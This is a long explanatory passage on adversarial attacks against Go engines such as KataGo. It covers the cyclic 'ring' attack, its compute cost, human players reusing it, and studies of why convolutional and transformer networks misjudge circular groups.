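| 1 (no search) | 100% of 1,000 games | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1,000,000 | 82% of 50 games | not tested |
| 10,000,000 | 72% of 50 games | not tested |

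The adversary's results against the unpatched engine rule out the possibility that the patch caused the losses, as it did with seki. This needed checking because the adversary had trained only against patched engines.

### How much search helps

KataGo does better against the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but it improves slowly. With its search increased more than 2,000-fold, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, it still loses about seven games in ten, and a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Each sample has only 50 games, so the figures of 82% and 72% are uncertain by ten points or more in either direction. The difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97% is too large for that. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also split the 10-million-visit search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make an engine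 somewhat weaker than the same number of visits would on one thread.

Win rates alone can't show whether search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. An engine that searches more might win more often because it forms fewer rings or because the adversary predicts its replies less accurately. Wang and colleagues therefore tested single positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an older version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won with correct play. Given more search, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. Search therefore does improve KataGo's judgement, at levels that are practical to run.

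The finished adversary partly made up for this. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that it won against KataGo at 10 million visits with 25 that the older version won against KataGo using much less search. For each game they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in the games with less search and 8.4 in the games with more. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations that a search has to consider, so the longer delay made the capture harder for KataGo to foresee.

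The most extreme test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits. KataGo searched each position with a billion visits, about a hundred times what engines use in typical computer tournaments, and still chose a losing move in all five. The test shows that some of the traps are beyond any search that is practical today, in positions where Pelrine could identify the right move by hand. It does not measure how often a billion visits would fail overall, because the positions came only from games that KataGo lost.

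### Was the attack cheap?

The pass attack took little compute by any standard, about three weeks on one V100 GPU. Whether the cyclic attack did too depends on the comparison. It took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the minimum estimate for training the victim, but more than four times the 513 GPU-days KataGo took in 2019 to beat ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo was already superhuman, so that version of KataGo could probably have beaten any human, while the cyclic adversary plays like a beginner.

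Much of the money spent on training the adversary went to running KataGo. The adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but every game in the late stages of the curriculum had to include KataGo's deep search. An attacker who wants to beat a victim that searches deeply has to supply the compute for that search during training.

A less ambitious attack would have needed less compute. Against the patched engine at 4,096 visits, the adversary was winning 65% of games after 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. It reached 94% after 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%. The remaining thousand GPU-days raised the win rate by less than two points at this setting, though they included training against much deeper search. Even the 65% version took more compute than KataGo's original training run, which used 513 GPU-days.

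These figures are approximate because Wang and colleagues converted the time from four other types of GPU, and the true percentages may be smaller because KataGo's total is a lower bound. But the figures leave out all training runs except those that produced the final adversaries. They also leave out the work of the researchers, who had to notice that the pass attack was getting in the way and write a patch to block it. "Low-budget" is a fair description in the sense that training the adversaries took much less computation than training KataGo, but it is misleading if it suggests that an amateur with a home computer could have found the cyclic attack in the same way.

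### A narrow skill

The adversaries beat KataGo despite being weak Go players. Wang and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that a more efficient training method had simply produced a better engine than KataGo, which they would have hesitated to call an attack. The cyclic adversary lost to a novice and ranked at about 17 kyu, and the pass adversary was weaker still. According to *Human games*, a page of game records on the researchers' website, Tony Wang beat the pass adversary by 314.5 points with White and 253.5 with Black.

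Even among KataGo networks, the adversaries were effective against only some. As the pass adversary trained against the latest network, its win rate against an older and weaker one fell to about 22%. The finished cyclic adversary beat that older network easily but did badly against a much earlier one. Pelrine's analysis of games from the middle of training suggests why. The earliest network seemed no better at seeing the danger, but it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. The stronger networks had learned not to waste moves like this.

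Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. In all these games the adversary still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so the predictions were often wrong.

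Even these low rates are remarkable for a 17-kyu player, who would not expect to win once in thousands of games against engines that the best humans almost never beat. Thirteen wins are very unlikely to be luck, so the other engines must share at least part of the weakness. We can't tell from the rates how much of it they share. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may evaluate rings better than KataGo, or the adversary may have failed to lead them into the right positions because it predicted their moves as if it were playing KataGo. Pelrine copied the attack by hand and beat Leela Zero too, which supports the second explanation.

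### What a trained attack can establish

A successful attack of this kind makes the weakness hard to dispute. The moves are legal and the games are on record, so anyone can see that KataGo lost without trusting the judgement of the adversary or the researchers. David Wu and others in the computer Go community have independently confirmed both attacks.

As with the poker programs, a failed attack would have shown much less than a successful one. Each training run tends to converge on one weakness and explore no others once the adversary is winning. Without the patch, the researchers might have found only the passing trick and concluded that a modest amount of search makes KataGo safe. The adversary that started from different weights found the seki trap but not the ring. Nobody knows how many other weaknesses a different starting point or curriculum would have revealed, so no number of failed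 runs could prove that an engine has none.

The victim network was also frozen, whereas real developers can respond to an attack. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the researchers then had to train new attacks, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes. A frozen victim is realistic for a product whose network doesn't change after release, but it gives the attacker more time than one that developers keep updating.

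Searching for failures is unusually easy in Go because each game produces a clear result with no extra work, and the attacker can lose any number of games. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be especially hard to exploit, so a successful attack would be a bad sign for other systems. But they also accept that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable.

An adversary trained by reward has no general description of its winning method that it could adjust when an opponent plays differently from KataGo. Its game records show that KataGo loses ring-shaped groups of stones, and a person who studied the records could work out such a description and try the method on other engines.

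## People beating Go engines and other game programs

Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records, then used it to beat several engines without computer help during the games. Pelrine's level is 6 dan, according to *Game analysis* by FAR AI, the research organisation where Pelrine and several of the study's other authors worked. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares this level to that of an international master in chess, which is below professional level but unusually strong for an amateur.

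Pelrine played most of the games on KGS under the server's normal conditions. The opponent, JBXKata005, was a customised KataGo unconnected with the researchers and the strongest bot on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, according to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine then gave the bot head starts of 3, 5 and 9 stones and still won every time. Fifteen games are too few to measure a win rate precisely, and a player who wins 70% of the time would occasionally do this well, but an amateur playing normal Go would expect to lose all fifteen.

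Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In that game, KataGo used a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. At 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. The trained adversary had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, although Leela Zero searched up to ten times as much in the adversary's games as in Pelrine's.

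An experienced player who commented on the post by Gleave and colleagues suggested that the adversary did worse against unfamiliar engines because it had memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring, and engines that play differently don't follow them. Pelrine knew what the sequences were for and could look for other moves that served the same purpose.

### One game, stage by stage

Wang and colleagues published positions from several of Pelrine's games. In the win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White.

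By move 36, Pelrine had placed a small white group near the top right to serve as the inside of the future ring. The group is bait, since an engine tends to surround enemy stones in an area it is trying to control. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which explains to human players how to carry out the attack, recommends giving this group just enough space to live. Dead stones in the engine's territory can also serve this purpose.

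By move 95, KataGo's stones surrounded most of the white group but left a gap. Pelrine had made closing the gap KataGo's best move, so completing the ring was not a mistake in itself.

By move 122, Pelrine had surrounded the ring from the outside. The outer stones only have to cut the ring off from the rest of KataGo's stones and last longer than the ring does, so they don't have to be alive. KataGo could still defend, so Pelrine had to make the capture certain before the danger was close enough for the search to find. This is possible because, according to the recipe, an engine that rates its group as safe tends to play elsewhere, often with small, cautious moves, which gives the attacker free turns to fill liberties.

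By move 210, none of KataGo's stones in the top right could escape, and KataGo resigned.

Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, and failed to do so in the one loss on KGS. The attack is also risky before the capture is complete. In the win over Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move at move 95 to attempt the encirclement. At move 156, Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the surrounding groups. It did not, and it resigned at move 199.

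The nine-stone game is the most striking, because the bot's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inside group from the start. Pelrine completed the encirclement at move 141, but it had many gaps. The bot could easily have made its group live or captured important white stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

### Other players and other engines

Wang and colleagues report that people outside the research team have used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, the open-source program Sai, and FineArt, a strong engine from the Chinese company Tencent. One of the researchers, commenting under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine extra stones at the start.

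The same user had shown FineArt and another strong Chinese engine, Golaxy, misjudging prepared positions with rings. The researcher treated this as weaker evidence than a win from an empty board, because a player still has to lead the engine into such a position. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* later listed both engines as vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Most of these reports omit the number of failed attempts, so they show that the weakness is widespread but not how often a typical player can exploit it.

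It is less clear how strong a player has to be. In late 2022, before Pelrine's results appeared, members of the Online Go Server's forum tried to copy the adversary's games. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one member summarized the method as surrounding KataGo's circular group from both inside and outside. Another got KataGo to let a large group die but still lost the game after neglecting the rest of the board. A third posted a win against a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move, a measure of search close to visits.

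A member of another Go forum, writing in RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, says that a 5-kyu player on that server, about the level of an ordinary club player, attacked successfully, probably in the same game. If the bot's network was about as strong as the one that Wang and colleagues attacked, 50 visits would give it a rating near 3,700, which only the best professionals reach. But this is a single reported win, and the bot searched far less than Pelrine's opponents did.

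Beginners probably cannot use these attacks to beat KataGo. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a newcomer who tried to imitate the pass adversary and lost. The cyclic attack is harder because the attacker must keep one group alive, contain another and judge when the territory elsewhere is sufficient. A strong amateur can do all this reliably, and a club player perhaps sometimes. *Adversarial policies in Go* records that Pelrine has since copied a different kind of attack, which the researchers found against a later KataGo network.

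### Whose win was it?

The Financial Times, which first reported Pelrine's wins, credited another computer with finding the flaw. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* said that Pelrine "had a bit of help" from a program that had played more than a million games against KataGo. On LessWrong, readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued about whether Pelrine's wins counted as a human victory.

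One commenter called the post's framing misleading, arguing that humans were carrying out a strategy found by a KataGo-style training program and had not overtaken the engines. The commenter said that finding the strategy took perhaps 7% to 14% of the computation that went into KataGo.

The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. Someone due to play Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would study his games with an engine. If the engine found a refutation of one of his favourite openings and the player won with it, nobody would credit the win to the computer, to a friend who suggested the move, or to whoever wrote an opening book. On this view, a match tests what the players know at the board, wherever they learned it.

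The commenter's answer depended on the amount of access. If someone could question a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it, the commenter thought it would be borderline whether a person using that program had beaten Carlsen. The commenter also thought that with enough help from an engine, the person would clearly no longer be the one playing.

The author cared about how much the player had to understand. Nobody can memorise a winning reply to every possible move, so the player has to learn something shorter from the computer, such as a tactic or a strategy, and apply it to new positions. That is most of what it means to play chess or Go. But the author accepted that if the computer's advice were two silly opening moves that somehow made Carlsen play at random, following it wouldn't count as beating him.

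Pelrine could not have relied on a memorised sequence, because the method worked against several engines, with either colour, and with nine enemy stones already on the board. Pelrine also adapted the method. One engine, which the researchers had built on a different kind of neural network, searched 65,536 positions per move. Against it, Pelrine took particular care to give the surrounding groups many liberties. The engine then had to detect the danger very early to save its ring, and it failed to do so.

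However, the commenter was right about the discovery. Pelrine started from the records of a compute-intensive training run and knew from them that the plan could win. That knowledge is valuable because KataGo evaluates the attacker's position as losing until shortly before the capture. The games are good evidence that a person can understand and reuse such a weakness, but we can't tell from them whether Pelrine would have found it alone.

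### What players already knew

People had noticed the problem with rings before anyone trained the adversary. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dates the discovery to around 2020 or 2021 and recalls testing the open-source engines Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo, which all misjudged the same positions. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu links the problem to a rare shape players call a two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself and can sometimes live without ordinary eyes.

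The Financial Times was therefore not quite right to call the flaw previously unknown, but nobody seems to have developed a way to win by exploiting it before. Wu describes the adversary as the first program set up to play for these positions. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after they had trained the adversary. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, by Wu's estimate, so there was little reason to treat the misjudgement as serious.

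Players and developers knew of several other weaknesses, and had already fixed some of them in KataGo. The simplest involves the ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn. One player threatens to capture a group that has a single way to escape. After the escape, the attacker makes the same threat one space further along the diagonal. This continues across the board until the fleeing stones reach the edge or enemy stones and die, or reach friendly stones and survive. A human can follow the diagonal by eye, but an engine has to connect the first move with a stone that may be dozens of moves away, and many engines get this wrong even with thousands of playouts. A member of the Online Go Server's forum mentions specialists who could force Leela Zero into bad ladders, an exploit people used without a trained adversary. Wu solved most of the problem in KataGo by adding ordinary code that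 works out ladders and gives the answer to the network.

Another weakness is the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting. Some variations require unusual moves to avoid falling behind, and engines did not learn all of these moves through self-play. Wu added a large collection of the variations to KataGo's training. Smaller KataGo networks, which were never trained on them, can still misjudge the opening badly, as Wu explains in a later part of *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*.

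FAR AI saw the effect when it hired professionals to test its own engine, which had not trained on those variations either. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, opened with the flying dagger, gained an early advantage and won. Li then agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the engine won by four points. Two games are weak evidence of the engine's general strength, but the moves of the first game show where it went wrong.

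The research on KataGo started partly because of a position that Michael Dennis, who co-wrote the study, designed by hand. In it, Black has several separate groups with two linking points between neighbours. If White plays on one of a pair of points, Black can connect the two groups by playing on the other. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any two groups. Once all the groups are connected, they enclose a large white group, which Black captures to win. A person can easily see this, but when KataGo plays the position against itself, Black loses 40% of the time.

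Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from having to play the simple strategy through a long sequence without a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if Black needed 20 correct replies and got each one right 97.5% of the time, it would fail in about 40% of games. Nobody could use the position to beat KataGo, however, because no normal game would reach it.

Ordinary use also exposes smaller faults. When a professional finds a better move than KataGo's analysis suggests, Wu sometimes adds the position to the engine's training. People much weaker than KataGo have been correcting it this way for years. Wang and colleagues argue that the ring was different because it combined three properties that the known faults had only separately: it worked against the best engines even with very deep search, it consistently won the game, and it did not depend on an exact sequence of moves.

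### Chess and Dota 2

In other games, people have found ways to beat strong programs without training an attacker. In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, which many players considered the strongest chess engine of the time, in an online game with three minutes for each player. Nakamura locked the pawns together so that neither side could easily attack, then moved pieces back and forth. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka's evaluation put it ahead, so it opened the position instead of allowing the draw, and Nakamura won after 271 moves.

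Chess players had long known that engines handled blocked positions badly, because the important plans were longer than the engines could search. As with KataGo's rings, the engine overestimated its position, which helped its opponent. But Nakamura was one of the world's best blitz players, and one fast game cannot show how often the method worked.

OpenAI built a program for Dota 2, a video game in which two sides try to destroy each other's towers and base. The program learned a simplified one-against-one version of the game by self-play, and in August 2017 it beat several leading professionals. It also lost to much less accomplished players. One of the professionals, Pajkatt, won a game against an early version of the program after buying an unusual item, and OpenAI added the item to its training.

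OpenAI then let people at the game's world championship play against the program, and within days they found several ways to win. One was to lure the program's computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map while the player's own soldiers destroyed its tower. This required little skill at fighting. Other players bought equipment that made them faster than the program at the start. OpenAI described these tricks publicly.

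OpenAI's later program for the full five-against-five game was harder to beat. In April 2019, shortly after the program defeated the world champions, OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days. The program lost 42 of 7,257 competitive games, and only 29 of the 3,193 teams that tried beat it. Some teams must have won more than once, which suggests they found something they could repeat. But with only a few days to play, and most teams losing every game, people had much less chance to find a weakness than Go players had with KataGo.

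### Professionals without an exploit

A person can also beat a strong engine by playing well. Lee Sedol won the fourth game against AlphaGo in 2016 after losing the first three. *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016) reports that Lee struggled early on but took the lead towards the end of the nearly five-hour game, and AlphaGo resigned. DeepMind never released that version, so other players could not test whether Lee had found a weakness they could exploit again.

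In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo, receiving a two-stone handicap in each game. PC Gamer reported the result as a human first in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move by KataGo. He then won the next two.

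According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger because such a long opening settles a large area early and leaves less of the board on which to lose the lead. Shin won by 4.5 points. In the third game, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin avoided fights, built up territory steadily and won by 11.5 points.

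These reports value the two stones at between 17 and 18.5 points. KataGo therefore made up about 13 points in the second game and about 6 in the third, so it outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. The result was still unexpected. According to a discussion in Lantz's *Go lives*, FineArt wins about 90% of casual online games in which it gives professionals two stones. Those players had only a minute per move, though, while Shin had hours. None of the reports mentions a ring or a similar trick. Shin's match suggests that KataGo's average-case lead over the best human may be smaller than many people thought, at least under these time limits, but it provides little evidence about KataGo's worst case.

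### Why some weaknesses take years to find

Visitors to a tournament found tricks against OpenAI's first Dota 2 program within days, but Go players used KataGo for about three years without learning to win with rings. Part of the reason may be that Dota 2 players can tell sooner whether an idea is working. A Dota 2 player who leads the enemy soldiers away can watch the tower weaken, but when a Go player starts to build a ring, the position looks bad by normal standards and the capture may come more than a hundred moves later. Strong players have the skill to carry out the attack, but they are also the most likely to see that the position is bad and give up on it.

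An organised group might still have found the attack. Wu already knew that engines misjudged rings, so someone could have tested whether a player could force one. If a group had listed 1,000 odd ideas and each had taken one person a week to try, 100 people would have finished in ten weeks. Nobody tried this, so we don't know whether a group would have recognised the right idea after it had failed a few times.

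Once the adversary's games were public, people needed very little time or computation to learn from them. Forum members had described the method in a sentence by the end of 2022, and players soon tried it on engines that the adversary had never faced. Players far below KataGo's level could understand, teach and check the weakness, but they had not found a way to exploit it until they saw a program do it.

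## Why KataGo misjudges circular groups

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it rates its own circular group as safe. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before the capture, long after a human would have defended the group.

Wang and colleagues measured this misplaced confidence with cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. An engine that estimates its probability of winning as $p$ and then loses gets a penalty of $-\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty at 4,096 visits was far above its self-play level for most of the game. It fell close to that level only about 40 or 50 moves before the end, and these games often continue for dozens of moves after the capture. In some games KataGo's estimate swung wildly before it settled. The adversary's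 estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

Even KataGo's wins are poor evidence that it has detected the threat. Pelrine examined ten of them, and in every one the adversary had built a ring or a ring missing one stone. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group, but most of those moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game that KataGo rated as won.

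### Counting liberties one stone at a time

David Wu's explanation, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, starts with how information moves through KataGo's network. The network was convolutional. It processed the board in dozens of layers, and in each layer every point updated its numbers from the three-by-three square around it. Information about one stone therefore needed at least ten of these layers to reach a stone ten points away, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. KataGo also had some layers that shared averages over the whole board, but an average doesn't identify which liberties belong to which group.

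To judge a fight, the network needs to estimate how many liberties each group has. Wu suggests that it learns to pass running totals along connected stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, its eastern neighbour passes it 3, and its western neighbour passes it 1. The stone then passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east, and its estimate for the whole group is 5.

This works on a line of stones. Number the stones in order and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties that stone $i$ has, assuming that no two stones share a liberty. After $k$ rounds of passing, stone $i$ has the total

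$$T_i(k)=\ell_i+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\ell_{i-j}+\ell_{i+j}\right)$$

There are no stones beyond the ends of the line, so those terms are zero. Once the messages from both ends have arrived, the total is correct and stops changing. The same is true of a group with branches, because no message can return to the stone it started from.

On a ring, the numbering wraps around and the messages keep circulating. In an invented example, 16 connected stones have 4 liberties, one each next to stones 1, 5, 9 and 13. The table shows how the total at stone 8 changes, first with the stones in a line and then with stone 16 joined to stone 1.

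| Rounds of passing | Total on the line | Total on the ring |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 |

After 32 rounds, the ring appears to have 16 liberties when it has 4. The opponent can capture it in four moves, but by this count the engine has twelve moves to spare and can safely play elsewhere. Stopping after eight rounds would give the right count for stone 8, but a stone at one end of the line needs 15 rounds for its count to reach the other end.

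A method that works on every shape has to record which points it has already counted. Wu compares counting without a record to a common programming error, in which a routine that explores a network doesn't check where it has already been, so it works on branching structures but fails on loops. Counting this way is mathematically less elegant, but it needs less memory, so Wu thinks a neural network is more likely to learn it first.

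Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause this problem, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such eyes appear in nearly every game. Large rings are far rarer, and Wu estimates that they appear in under 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The simpler method would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it.

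In early 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident that the error comes mainly from a convolutional network and a shortage of examples, even if this account's details about passing totals are wrong. Wu said there was no explicit evidence yet that the network counts in this way.

Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary code calculates some liberty counts and feeds them to KataGo's network, because engines sometimes failed to account for an opponent's capture of a very large group on the next move. According to Wu's 2019 paper, this input marks only groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to compute larger totals itself. But a ring that is one or two moves from capture should be marked, and KataGo often still rates it as safe, so a wrong total can't be the whole error. The network may also misjudge the ring's eyes. Wu later wrote ring positions for KataGo's training that varied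 both the number of liberties and the number of eyes that look false but are real.

### Breaking the ring

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that miscounting is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the miscounting hypothesis. KataGo handles interior liberties well except when there is a large ring, where it fails consistently, so he concluded that the ring must cause the failure.

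Wu tested this by editing positions. The network misjudged KataGo's stones when they formed a closed loop around an enemy group, but judged them correctly in two other kinds of position where they surrounded the group without forming a closed loop. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the surrounding stones or shared with the enemy group inside.

Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. They designed one pair by hand, with few moves available, and broke the ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. This left the score, liberty counts, best moves and status of every group unchanged. They took a second pair from a team member's game against KataGo. Swapping the colour of one stone broke the ring and changed the score by at most a point, without changing who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the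 two positions in each pair very differently.

These edits are stronger evidence than the lost games that the ring itself causes the error. In a normal game, a ring comes with other features that might cause it, such as a large group, an enemy group inside it and a long fight. The matched positions keep those features and remove only the closed loop. But they don't show what the network computes, because breaking the ring would correct the error whether the network overcounts the group's liberties, wrongly credits it with eyes, or wrongly treats it as connected to something safe.

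The loop may not need to be complete. In some of the games Pelrine examined, KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats such a group as a ring. Go players often treat two stones as connected if the opponent can't cut them apart, and the network may have learned to do the same. If so, a count could travel across the gap.

### Inside the network

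Wang and colleagues also searched the network for where the misjudgement arises. Each layer contains 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. When a single stone closes or breaks a ring, the channels whose activations change most might be involved in the error.

Wang and colleagues first gave the same ring position to nine versions of KataGo's network: the one they had attacked, four older ones and four newer ones. The newest two had trained on ring positions that KataGo's developers had added as a defence. All nine networks produced similar activations up to about layer 11. The newest then began to diverge from the attacked network, markedly around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. When Wang and colleagues averaged the activations within each channel, both networks trained on rings diverged from the other seven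 after layer 21.

The clearest difference was at layer 26, where two or three channels changed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared a ring with its broken version using only the attacked network. Training on rings had changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. At layer 25, the activations were still fairly similar.

Two more comparisons tested whether the channels respond specifically to rings. In one, Wang and colleagues started with a broken ring and changed a stone that did not affect its shape. The channels did not change. In the other, the ring was alive and KataGo was winning, so its favorable evaluation was correct. Closing the ring still changed the channels, but by less.

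This locates a symptom of the error, but probably not its cause, because the networks had begun to diverge at least five layers before layer 26. A channel might also differ only because the evaluation does. If a network's evaluation switches from a win to a loss, any channel that carries information about who is winning will change too, perhaps across the whole board. The living ring is some evidence against this explanation, since the channels changed even though KataGo was winning in both versions, but they changed less there.

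To test whether the channels cause the error, a researcher could run the network on a position with a ring, replace the activations in those two or three channels with the ones from the matched position without a ring, and then run the remaining layers. If this corrected the evaluation, the error would depend on those channels; otherwise, they would be a side effect. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a possible target for interventions but do not report any.

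Even a successful replacement would not confirm Wu's hypothesis, which predicts more specifically that some channels contain totals that grow from stone to stone along a line and keep growing around a ring. Haoxing Du, who had studied the policy network of Leela Zero, wrote in the same discussion as Wu that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not made much progress. Du still expected that getting a rough idea of why the attack works would not be very hard.

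### An engine without convolutions

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the other open-source engines with the same weakness also used convolutional networks, so convolutions were a plausible cause. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, were an alternative. Their attention mechanism lets each point on the board use information from every other point within a single layer, so the information does not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. When Wu proposed the hypothesis, nobody Wu knew had tried a transformer in Go, and Wu was unsure whether one would have the same weakness.

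To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained an engine much as KataGo's developers do, but with a 16-layer transformer in place of the convolutions. Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by humans or convolutional engines and could have copied their faults. This one trained from scratch on only its own games, using 563 V100 GPU-days of compute.

The resulting engine was strong enough for a meaningful test. FAR AI estimates its rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits per move, comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points. It was still weaker than a convolutional engine using the same computation per move.

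The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this engine at 512 visits, close to its rate against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, and it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This extra training took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of what it took to train the engine.

In one of these games, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had formed its inner group by move 49. The engine completed a ring around that group at move 248 and captured it at move 255. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a second inner group. By move 283 the engine could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. When Pelrine beat this engine by hand, the inner group was square, like those in some of the original adversary's wins.

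The transformer misjudged circular groups even on 11-by-11 boards, where the rings are short. Attention can also connect any two points in one layer, whatever the size of the board, so long distances are unlikely to be the main difficulty.

Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the error, and the part of Wu's hypothesis that relies on them is at best incomplete. The idea of double counting could still be right, since a transformer could also learn to add up liberties without recording which ones it has already included. That method would still be simpler and would work in almost every training game. Tseng and colleagues' result does not show whether the transformer makes the same internal mistake as KataGo or a different one with the same outcome. They also accept that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might not have the problem.

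A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post presenting these experiments, had suspected that convolutions were the cause. The commenter conceded the point but noticed that the attack on the transformer looked different, with unusually dense boards and small groups inside the ring. Wu advised against reading much into this, because the kind of ring an adversary ends up using is fairly arbitrary.

### Too few rings to learn from

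Since convolutions have been ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely candidate. The engines known to have the weakness all learned from self-play, or probably did in the case of FineArt and Golaxy, which are closed-source but likely follow similar designs. A blind spot that both sides share in self-play would explain the error, but this is an argument by elimination. Tseng and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical engine without self-play, and they say the weakness might also come from deep learning more generally.

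Ju et al. (2024) come closer to such a comparison in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One network used only convolutions, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both then played the original cyclic adversary from positions in 24 of its games where a ring had already formed, with 30 games from each position.

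The attack beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore did much worse than this baseline, and the mixed network did about the same.

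These results make it harder to blame self-play, because a network trained without it can also misjudge rings. They also suggest that the network's design does matter, at least for how often it fails. The mixed network was also better at ladders, correctly predicting the outcome of 80% of them against 59% for the other network, so it may be better at long patterns in general. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against either network, and the mixed network's advantage may not survive retraining. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary, but it lost most of its games once the adversary had adapted.

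A shortage of circular groups in the training games would explain the failures in both studies. These groups are rare in both human games and self-play, so a network trained on either has few examples to learn from. Self-play makes the shortage harder to fix, because an engine that never attacks circular groups doesn't generate the games it needs to learn to defend them.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu later attributes the misjudgment mainly to this shortage. Wu adds that what a network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings, which come in an enormous number of varieties. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing an outside group to see which runs out of liberties first, trying to make eyes, or both. Some liberties may depend on a ko, and there can be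 another ring inside the ring.

If ten yes-or-no features of a ring mattered, there would be 1,024 kinds of ring. If 1 in 1,000 of KataGo's 57 million training games contained a large ring, the engine would have seen only about 56 of each kind, many of them from early in training, when it played badly. People need far fewer examples because they can apply the ordinary rule for counting liberties to a shape they have never seen.

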